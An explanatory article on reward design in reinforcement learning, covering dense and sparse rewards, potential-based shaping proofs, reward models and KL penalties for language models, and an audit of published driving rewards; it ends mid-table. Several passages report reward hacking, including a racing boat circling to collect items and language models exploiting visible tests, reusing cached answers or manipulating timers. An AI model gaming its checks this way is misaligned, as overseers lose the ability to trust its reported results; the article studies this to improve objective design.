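# What hand-engineered dense rewards in robotics teach about specifying objectives

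## Reward functions and why engineers make them dense

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Engineers use reinforcement learning to make robots walk and grasp, to race simulated cars and, at large scale since 2022, to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions. In each case someone has to decide what earns reward, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns it, even if that person intended something else.

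People who train robots and racing agents usually write the reward as a sum of smaller terms that gives the agent feedback at every step, rather than rewarding only the final outcome. They train the agent, watch the result, and change the terms until the behaviour looks right. They have a good reason to do this, but it also has some well-known drawbacks, and training a racing car illustrates both.

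### The vocabulary, on a race track

For example, an agent might learn to drive a simulated car around a track as fast as possible. Many times a second, it reads the **state**, which here consists of the car's speed, its heading, its distance to the track's edges, and the curve ahead. It then picks an **action**, here a steering angle and how much to accelerate or brake. The agent picks actions using its **policy**, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. Training adjusts these probabilities. After each action, the agent receives a **reward**, which is a single number.

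Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest **return**, the sum of rewards over the whole run, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The **discount factor** γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent maximizes only the next reward, and Sutton and Barto (2018, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*) call such an agent "myopic". Small differences in γ near 1 have large effects. Suppose the car acts ten times a second and takes 80 seconds to complete a lap. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the finish line, 800 steps away, counts for about one three-thousandth of the same reward now. At γ = 0.999, it counts for 45%. A low discount factor also discourages braking before a corner, because braking loses metres now to gain metres after the corner.

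The obvious reward for a racing agent is its lap time, given at the finish line. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "very sparse reward signal". A **sparse reward** comes only when the outcome is known, in this case once a lap, so the agent cannot easily tell which of its hundreds of actions made the lap slow. The team instead projected the car's position onto the track's centreline at every step and rewarded the metres gained since the step before. This is a **dense reward**, which gives informative feedback at most or all steps.

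Rewarding metres gained does not by itself reward a faster lap, however, because the undiscounted total over one complete lap is the length of the track at any speed. Engineers can make time matter by fixing the duration of each run, so that a faster car gains more metres, or by applying a discount factor, so that early metres count for more than late ones. Fuchs and colleagues report that maximising progress closely approximates minimising lap time once the discount factor is high enough.

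Sparse rewards can contain the same mistake. Sutton and Barto pose an exercise in which a robot in a maze earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and the reader has to explain why the robot doesn't improve. One answer is that escaping returns exactly 1 whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so a robot that always gets out eventually can't increase its return. The usual reward for a maze is −1 for every step before escape. This reward is non-zero at every step but isn't dense in the useful sense, because a step towards the exit earns the same −1 as a step away from it.

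### Why a sparse reward can fail

Suppose a task takes 20 decisions in a row, with four options at each, and only one sequence succeeds. An agent that chooses at random gets all 20 right with probability (1/4)^20, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. At a thousand attempts a second, the first reward would take about 35 years on average. Until then, every attempt returns 0, even a near miss, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for favoring any action over another. Waiting longer is a poor remedy because each additional decision quadruples the average wait.

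If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 immediately after each correct choice, it can settle the decisions one at a time. Each takes at most four tries, so 80 tries are enough for all 20 decisions.

Real tasks are easier than this calculation suggests, because many different sequences of actions usually succeed. The calculation also overstates the benefit of a dense reward, because it assumes that the designer already knows the correct choice at every step. Someone who knew that about driving would hardly need reinforcement learning. In practice, the designer rewards something that usually accompanies the right choice, such as metres gained, and much of the later trouble comes from the cases where it doesn't.

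Another way to make a sparse reward workable is to start from a policy better than random. Language models have read an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so a sparse reward often works for them. But a better starting policy only postpones the problem, which returns as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, independently, it completes 20 steps about 12% of the time, which is plenty to learn from, but it completes 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning.

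### Three things in one formula

A single line of reward code often mixes three things that are useful to distinguish. The **task metric** is the measure of success the designers care about, such as winning a race cleanly. The **reward proper** is their attempt to express that metric in numbers the agent can collect. A **shaping reward** is an extra reward meant to speed up learning, not to express what the designers want.

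The reward in *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) mixes terms that describe the goal with terms that help training. It is the sum of progress along the centreline, a termination term and a penalty on actions. Progress is a proxy for lap time. The termination term gives a large bonus for completing a lap and penalises the agent when a run ends early because the car left the track, took damage or made too little progress. Finishing undamaged is plausibly part of the goal, but the rule about low progress looks more like a way to avoid wasting training time. The action penalty discourages outputs outside the range the controls accept, which has no bearing on how a race is judged, and the designers say that it stabilised training.

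Some reward terms are hard to classify as true reward or shaping reward. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a reward that penalizes abrupt changes of steering angle. Smooth steering would be a goal in itself for a taxi, but in a time trial it is only guidance on how to drive fast. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) concede that the boundary between the two kinds of reward is unclear when nobody has written down the true objective.

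Sutton and Barto are firm that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should earn reward for winning and nothing for taking pieces, since otherwise it might learn to take pieces and lose. They think knowledge about good play belongs in the agent's starting policy or in its starting estimate of the return from each state. Knox and colleagues agree, and ask designers to justify exceptions.

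Engineers break the rule anyway, mostly because of the arithmetic above. In driving, for example, much of a trip's value becomes known only at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe that practitioners rarely use sparse rewards because agents struggle to learn from them, so designers search by trial and error for a dense formula that both expresses the goal and guides the learner. They also point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule in their textbook by giving one agent a bonus that encourages it to explore.

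The rule seems right about which policy should count as best, but it is less helpful to an engineer whose agent has never reached the goal. Knox and colleagues warn that a shaping term can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can ever reach. The designer sees the improvement at once in a steeper learning curve, but the harm may not show. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in a score attached to each state, is guaranteed to avoid this harm because it has **policy invariance**, meaning that the set of best policies is the same with the shaping reward as without it.

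Without such a guarantee, the agent may earn more reward from the extra terms than from completing the task. **Reward hacking** is earning high reward in a way that defeats the designers' intent; *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improving the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts in it. In the textbook case, which Yang and colleagues retell, a boat in a racing game was rewarded partly for collecting items. It learned to circle a small area, collecting the same ones repeatedly, and never finished the race, although its reward alone would have suggested that training was going well. A weak agent may behave well only because it has not found the loophole, and hacking tends to get worse as agents get better at optimising, a pattern that *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) traces through several earlier studies.

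### Rewards for language models

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Yang and colleagues map the terms of reinforcement learning onto this process, which is useful to compare with the racing car.

| Term | Racing car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Speed, heading, distance to the track's edges | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | Steering, throttle and brake | The next token |
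| Policy | A neural network that starts out random | The language model, which starts out fluent |
| Reward | Metres gained, at every step | Usually one number, for the finished response |
| Discount factor | Below 1 | Usually exactly 1 |

With no discounting and one reward at the end, a correct answer of fifty words earns the same as one of five thousand, just as in the maze robot's case. Engineers who want short answers often add a separate term for length.

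Nobody can write a formula for the reward a helpful reply should get. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard alternative. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a **reward model**, a neural network that scores a response. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well. AI judges can replace the human ones.

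The reward model learns from comparisons alone. It gives each response a score r, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A leads by 1 point, the judge should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88%. Adding 100 to every score would not change these percentages. Unlike a reward in metres, a reward model's score has no fixed zero and no meaning outside the training run.

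A reward model of this sort is sparse because it gives one score per response. A **process reward model** is the dense version, with a score for each intermediate step of an answer or task. Lambert notes that the labels behind these models typically record whether a step is correct, which need not mean that it leads towards the solution. A page of correct algebra that doesn't help solve the problem could therefore score well. A process reward differs in this way from metres along a track, which measure movement towards the finish.

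Some tasks need no learned judge because a program can check the result, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or running unit tests on code. A reward based on such a check is called a **verifiable reward**. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends these checks wherever the task allows them because they take few resources to run, return the same score every time, and let the engineer know exactly what is being rewarded. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that verifiable rewards were adopted to stop models from hacking learned reward models. Open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such check, so learned reward models remain in use.

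"Verifiable" means only that a program can run the check, which may still miss what the designers wanted. *EvalSafetyGap* cites reports from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that models exploited visible tests, reused cached answers or manipulated the timer measuring their work. It also cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This comparison covers one model family on one benchmark, so it suggests but does not establish a link with this kind of training.

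The remaining piece is the **KL penalty**, a charge for moving the language model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians behind the measure.) Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference. The distance D_KL is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes each response than the reference does. The number β sets the price. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, one of which scores 2 points higher. At β = 1 the higher-scoring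 response becomes about 7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1 it becomes nearly 500 million times as likely.

The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near such text, and that without it training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors. But the penalty discourages good departures as well as bad ones. It also requires a reference policy worth staying close to, which a car that begins by steering at random does not have.

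Hand-written robot rewards and the learned reward models used for language models differ in ways that could matter. Anyone can read a hand-written reward term by term and see what each term encourages, but nobody can read a reward model that way, because it is a large network. Robots also often learn from scratch, while a language model starts with most of what it needs. In both cases, though, the outcome engineers want is too rare or too hard to measure, so they reward something else that usually goes with it. This raises the question of which lessons from hand-written rewards still apply when the reward is learned and the agent works in language.

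## Theory: what can be added to a reward without changing the best behaviour

A designer who adds a shaping reward wants the agent to learn faster but still end up with the same behaviour. Many extra rewards change that behaviour, including some that look obviously helpful. A short calculation proves that one family of rewards never changes it, provided that training meets a few conditions. The same calculation shows that the metres-gained reward in racing specifies a slightly different objective from the one it appears to specify.

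### A loop worth more than the goal

Picture an agent on a row of squares, five steps from a goal worth 10. Reaching the goal ends the run. To help the agent along, the designer adds +1 for each step nearer the goal and nothing for a step back. The discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that steps forward and back forever then earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{0.0199} \approx 50$$

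Walking straight to the goal earns 14.5 in total, 4.9 for the five steps and 9.6 for the goal. Never arriving earns more, so it is the best policy. The classic example from practice is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles.

A larger goal reward would fix this, but how large it must be depends on the discount factor. Here, an agent next to the goal does better by entering at once if the goal is worth more than about 49. If the designer later raises γ to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted, the loop becomes worth about 500 and the problem returns.

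The problem is that stepping back has no penalty. Subtracting 1 from the reward for each step back cuts the value of the loop from 50 to about 0.5, which nearly fixes the problem. An exact fix has to take the discount into account.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a score Φ(s), called the **potential**, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the discounted change in this score on top of its ordinary reward:

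$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one, in any Markov decision process (the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action).

To prove it, add up the shaping rewards over a run of N steps, discounting each as usual:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

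The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁). The second step contributes −Φ(s₁), which the discount turns into −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every state in between, leaving only −Φ(s₀) from the start and γ^NΦ(s_N) from the end, where N is the number of steps. In a run that never ends, γ^N shrinks to zero, so the end term vanishes as long as Φ is bounded. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged.

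On the row of squares, a natural potential Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal. The agent starts at Φ = −5, so every policy collects a total of 5 from shaping.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With +1 per step nearer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

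The last row may look odd because standing still earns −0.99 × 5 + 5 = 0.05 at every step, for a discounted total of 5 if it continues forever. Under the theorem, a loop may earn some shaping reward, but no more than any other behaviour from the same start, so looping never gives an advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, makes this point to correct the common claim that a loop earns none.

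### Whether other forms are safe

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based shaping term or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may make a worse policy score highest.

For any shaping reward that is not potential-based, somebody could build an environment in which it changes the best behaviour, but it may be harmless in others. The +1 for each step nearer the goal is harmless in a corridor where the agent can wait or advance but cannot go back. If the agent can also go back, it can earn more by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal. A designer who departs from the potential-based form relies on knowledge of the environment, and should check that knowledge again whenever the simulator or the robot changes.

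Several researchers have used this freedom to add exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states, without changing the best behaviour. These bonuses rarely have the potential-based form. One method that Bahrpeyma reviews lets the agent collect any bonus but subtracts all of it before the episode ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) instead uses the agent's estimates of future reward to correct the bonus at each step, so that an action that is worse for the task should never earn more in total than a better one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, this method kept the benefit of the bonus, while earlier corrections did no better than plain exploration. The method's guarantee assumes that the training algorithm settles on stable policies.

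Proofs in this area deserve some suspicion. In 2015 one group published a method for converting any reward into a potential-based one, which would have let designers add any reward they liked without changing the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* recounts how later work showed that the conversion can change the best policy. The replacement method fades the added reward out during training instead of trying to make it safe to keep permanently.

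### What metres gained really rewards

Fuchs and colleagues paid their racing agent for the metres it gained along the centreline. Write l(s) for the car's position in metres, counted from the start and continuing from lap to lap. The reward is then l(s′) − l(s). This looks like potential-based shaping with Φ = l, but the γ is missing. Putting it in and correcting for it gives

$$l(s') - l(s) = \big[\gamma\, l(s') - l(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,l(s')$$

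The bracketed term is potential-based, so it does not change which policy is best. Position has no upper limit here, but it grows at most linearly with time while γ^N shrinks exponentially, so the cancellation still holds. The best policy therefore depends only on the other term, (1 − γ)l(s′), which is a small reward at every step for how far along the track the car already is.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison on a simulated humanoid robot, distinguishes direct rewards, which are based on the current value of a score, from potential-based ones, which are based on improvement in it. A reward for metres gained has the same best policy as a direct reward for position, although it appears to reward improvement.

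Over a run, this second term adds up to a weighted average of the car's future positions. The position after the first step has weight 1 − γ, each later weight is γ times the one before, and the weights sum to 1. The agent's objective is therefore to be far along the track soon, and γ determines how soon. The average delay is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which engineers use as a rough measure of an agent's horizon. For a car that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds, and about 95% of the weight falls within the first thirty seconds. At γ = 0.999 the horizon is 100 seconds, longer than the 80-second lap in the earlier example.

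Suppose that braking early for a corner leaves the car 5 metres behind for two seconds and 3 metres ahead from then on. Two seconds is 20 steps, so early braking changes the weighted average by

$$3\gamma^{20} - 5\,(1-\gamma^{20})$$

This is positive only if γ is above about 0.977. Early braking is worth 1.5 metres at γ = 0.99 and −2.1 metres at γ = 0.95. An engineer who lowers the discount factor to stabilise training can therefore change the best way to take the corner without editing the reward function.

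If γ is 1, the second term vanishes and the reward for metres gained becomes pure potential-based shaping, so an undiscounted agent has no reason to finish a lap sooner. In runs of fixed duration, the agent does have a reason to drive faster, because the sum l(s_N) − l(s₀) then depends on the car's speed. Shaping is neutral only if the end term l(s_N) disappears, but here that term is the whole objective.

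Metres gained is a reasonable stand-in for lap time when γ is high. But a designer who adds it to a proper lap-time reward, thinking it is harmless help, has added a second objective. Adding only the term in brackets would leave the best behaviour unchanged.

The bracket can be negative even when the car is driving well. At 50 metres per second, the car gains 5 metres per step, so at the 1,000-metre mark it receives 0.99 × 1,005 − 1,000, or about −5. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives the general condition that, when the potential is positive, an increase smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. To earn a positive one at 1,000 metres, the car would have to gain more than 10.1 metres per step, which is about 364 km/h. Standing still would earn −10, so driving remains the better choice.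 Whether a learner finds this out early in training depends on what it has already tried and on its estimates of future reward.

### A potential is a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this role of expectations exact. He studied Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of **Q-values**. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for that state and action slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted highest Q-value for the next state.

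Take two such learners. The first receives potential-based shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Feed both the same experiences, and their tables change by the same amounts forever. The reason is visible in the error that drives each update. For the first learner it is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

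The second learner gets the two Φ terms from its table instead of the reward, but they enter the sum in the same places with the same signs. The two learners' tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses by comparing actions behaves identically in both learners. Wiewiora notes that nearly all commonly used rules choose this way.

A potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is. This helps explain the theorem, since a wrong guess does no permanent harm if experience eventually overwrites it. Sutton and Barto similarly advise putting knowledge about good play into the agent's starting estimates rather than the reward. For problems with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values in the agent's table of value estimates instead of using shaping rewards.

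His result implies that a badly chosen potential can slow learning enormously, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. If the starting values are too low, an agent can need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. Optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time, at least where actions have predictable effects.

### Potentials that change and episodes that end

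The original proof assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Designers often want to revise it as they or the agent learn more. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. Writing Φ_k for the potential in force at step k, the shaping reward becomes

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The terms still cancel as long as the code subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. Suppose the code adds 3 on arrival, but the state's potential is revised to 5 before the agent leaves. If the code then subtracts 5, the agent loses 2 for passing through. Such differences depend on the route, so they can change which route is best.

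Modern algorithms make this mistake easy because many store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each one repeatedly. Bahrpeyma compares three ways of handling the stored shaping rewards when the potential changes. Updating only the term for the state a step reaches breaks the cancellation. Updating the terms for both the starting state and the state reached gives valid shaping at that moment, but the learning target then changes with every revision of the potential. Keeping the rewards as first recorded preserves the cancellation along the original run, but each training batch then mixes rewards computed from many versions of the potential. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best in practice.

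A further restriction applies when the agent computes the potential from its own value estimates, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025). According to Bahrpeyma, when a potential depends on the learner's internal state, the guarantee covers an enlarged problem that treats that state as part of the environment, and it does not automatically carry over to the original task. The published analysis of the feedback between value estimates and reward covers learners that store their estimates in a table, and Bahrpeyma lists instability as the main risk once a neural network replaces the table.

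A more common problem is that practical training runs stop after some number of steps N, which leaves the term γ^NΦ(s_N) in the sum. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can reverse the agent's preferences. In its example, a run can finish in two places. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential one step away from both, the first yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ. At γ = 0.99 that is 990 against about 110, so the agent learns to finish in the place that gives no reward. The reversal occurs for any γ above 10/99.

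The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the run ends, so that the last step takes back whatever shaping reward the agent has accumulated. Grześ, who had earlier suggested setting the final shaping reward to zero instead, explains that this fails because the potentials of the states just before the end can then introduce the same distortion.

The rule covers every way a run can stop, including a time limit. If a run times out in the middle of an open field, the potential of that final state must be zero, though the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. A designer who thinks of the potential as a property of places is likely to miss this. When the potential comes from a neural network, the code has to set the final potential to zero, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) do in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model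 Guidance* for a potential learned from an AI model's judgements of images.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about which policy is best and does not guarantee that training will reach that policy any sooner. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested this with the most informative possible potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in any state has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action has a lower one. In each state, the agent only has to find the action with reward 0 and keep choosing it.

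On a 25-by-25 grid, a Q-learning agent whose table started at 0 soon learned to reach the far corner, though its performance took much longer to settle. Agents whose tables started at +1 or −1 did not reach it within 100,000 steps. When the table starts at +1, trying any action lowers its estimated value, so the agent keeps switching to actions it hasn't tried. Starting at −1 has the opposite effect: almost any action's estimate rises once tried, so the agent tends to repeat the first mediocre action it tries.

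They proposed adding a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode. This shifts the reward for every ordinary step by a fixed amount b, and the theorem still applies, so the best policy doesn't change. On a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a good distance-based potential, only the value of b that matched the table's starting values led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. With γ = 0.95 and a table starting at +1 or −1, the matching shift was only 0.05 per step in one direction or the other.

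When the same grid gave a reward of −1 for every step, the matching shift had a side effect. With the table starting at 0, the shift lowered the potential of every ordinary state by 20 but left the potential at the end of an episode at 0, so ending an episode anywhere raised the potential by about 20. Some agents got stuck returning to a square where a time limit had cut off an earlier run. The others learned very quickly.

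The general pattern held for neural networks on two small classic tasks. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, shifts of zero or below gave faster learning than no shaping, and positive shifts left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where each step costs 1, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and +1, and did best with +1, the shift that the analysis recommends. Each result is an average over ten training runs. These tasks don't show how large the effect would be on a real robot, but they do show that a policy-invariant change to the reward can still harm learning.

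Rescaling rewards can matter in the same way. Many systems do this during training to keep the numbers in a convenient range. Bahrpeyma points out that rescaling the combined reward can change the weight of the shaping term relative to the task reward, and suggests monitoring the two separately.

The theorem also guarantees little about a policy whose training stops early. Over a short stretch of n steps, shaping adds γ^nΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀) to the return, so an agent that hasn't yet learned what happens later gains by reaching states with high potential. That is the intended effect when the potential is good. But if the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal and a wall is in the way, the agent may walk up to the wall and stay there for a long time. Given unlimited experience, it will find the way round. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential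 can waste effort, but the damage is limited because the best policy remains the same. This is mathematically fair, but less comforting to a team that has a fixed budget and will deploy whatever policy it has at the end.

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best behaviour under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If a driving reward leaves out collisions, shaping may help the agent learn to drive recklessly sooner. Bahrpeyma makes a related point about learned reward models, which is that policy invariance is always relative to a known task reward. When a reward model stands in for human judgement, there is no separate task reward to compare with, so the theorem cannot show that the model's scores are right. It can still apply to a potential-based term added to those scores, even under a KL penalty, because the term shifts every policy's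 return by the same amount.

### Tasks that no reward can express

All of this assumes that some base reward expresses the task, which is not always true. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. It shows that a designer who can say exactly which policies are acceptable cannot always find such a reward that puts those policies above all the others. No such reward exists, for example, when an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

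For example, suppose a car should keep to one side of the road, and the designer doesn't mind which. The road has two sections, A and B, which the car visits in turn whatever it does. Four policies are possible: left on both sections, right on both, left then right, and right then left. The designer accepts only the first two, the consistent ones. Each policy's return is a contribution from section A plus a contribution from section B. The returns of the two consistent policies add up to the contributions from left on A, right on A, left on B and right on B. The returns of the two inconsistent policies add up to the same total. The two pairs therefore have the same average return whatever numbers the designer chooses, so the consistent policies cannot both have higher returns than both inconsistent ones.

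The designer can pick a side and reward only that, as most people would, or add a memory of the first choice to the state so that the reward can penalise departures from it. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists and finds one if it does. If none exists, the state may be missing something. The algorithm needs a complete model of a finite environment and a full statement of what counts as acceptable, and someone training a walking robot has neither.

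An experiment tested how often the problem arises, using random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so the results are weak evidence of how often they will meet the problem, but they do suggest that the impossible cases are not confined to a few contrived examples.

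In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives, including richer ones such as logical formulas over whole runs and rewards with several separate dimensions. They found that none both expresses everything the others can and is straightforward to optimise with current methods. They add that many methods for learning a reward from human judgements implicitly assume an ordinary step-by-step reward, and therefore inherit its limits.

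Part of this problem does not arise for language models, because their state contains all the text so far. A reward can require consistent spelling within one response by checking each word against the earlier ones. However, if the developers would accept either all-British or all-American spelling across separate conversations, but not a mixture, no reward that scores one response at a time can express that preference, by the same arithmetic as in the example of the two road sections.

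## Audits of published driving and racing rewards

Knox and colleagues audited 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Researchers have known since 1999 how to add guidance to a reward without changing the best policy, but none of the teams that the audit studied closely used that knowledge. Most of the rewards also gave a car more for crashing halfway to its destination than for staying parked.

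### How the audit worked

The auditors collected every paper on the subject that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, 13 in all, and added six from respected venues devoted to driving. From these 19 papers, published between 2017 and 2020, the auditors say they chose ten arbitrarily for close study. They wrote to the authors for information missing from the papers.

Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. Sometimes even the researchers didn't know the missing details. One highway-driving paper's first author couldn't say how many simulated seconds a time step lasted or how long the route was. Without such details, nobody can compare a reward given at every step with a one-time crash penalty.

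Knox and colleagues then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five in the table indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes advice on how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, 2 more arguably |
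| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better than another, but the better one earns less | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even at a crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 rewards, one of them for a racing game |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents keep doing something undesirable because it earns reward | 1 mild case |
| Missing attribute | The reward leaves out something people care about, so the agent is indifferent to it | 10 of 10 rewards |
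| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, which then counts twice | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained agent behaved well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

The result for missing attributes is the least certain, because the auditors compared each reward with their own list of what matters in driving, which includes passenger experience, fuel use and obeying the law. They call the exercise highly subjective.

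The finding on trial and error is firmer because it comes from the designers. All eight teams had written a weighted sum of terms and then changed the weights or the terms until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. This probably explains why the auditors found no blatant loopholes, since a designer who sees the car driving in circles will fix the reward before publishing. But a reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the algorithm and training length used during tuning, and later experiments tested this concern. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when a designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or is revising the true reward after observing the agent and reconsidering what the task requires.

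Practitioners outside driving also design rewards by trial and error. In a survey reported in Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, 92% of 24 expert practitioners had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

### Advice mixed in with the goal

The shaping terms in the 13 papers penalised cars for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, not steering straight and, in one case, having the turn signal on. One team rewarded overtaking. Most of these terms usually encourage reasonable driving, but a penalty for changing lanes still applies when the car moves over to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

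Eight of the ten closely studied rewards contained shaping. None of the eight teams responsible separated it from the true reward or argued that it was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. One of the two, which trained a car in a racing game, also reported that the car missed the best line through corners partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Only three of the eight teams reported the return their trained agents achieved. Without that figure, bad behaviour is hard to diagnose. If a trained car crashes often, readers can't tell whether training failed to maximise the reward or succeeded in maximising a bad one.

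Shaping remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and steering smoothness among the widely used reward terms. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre. It also rewards both metres gained along the lane and speed at each step. Speed summed over equal time steps is distance, so apart from discounting, the two terms reward the same thing twice.

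### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared two cases that are easy to rank. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards they studied closely, but in the tenth paper's task a collision appeared to be impossible.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
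|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection with poor visibility | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, CARLA simulator's original paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, partly learned by imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
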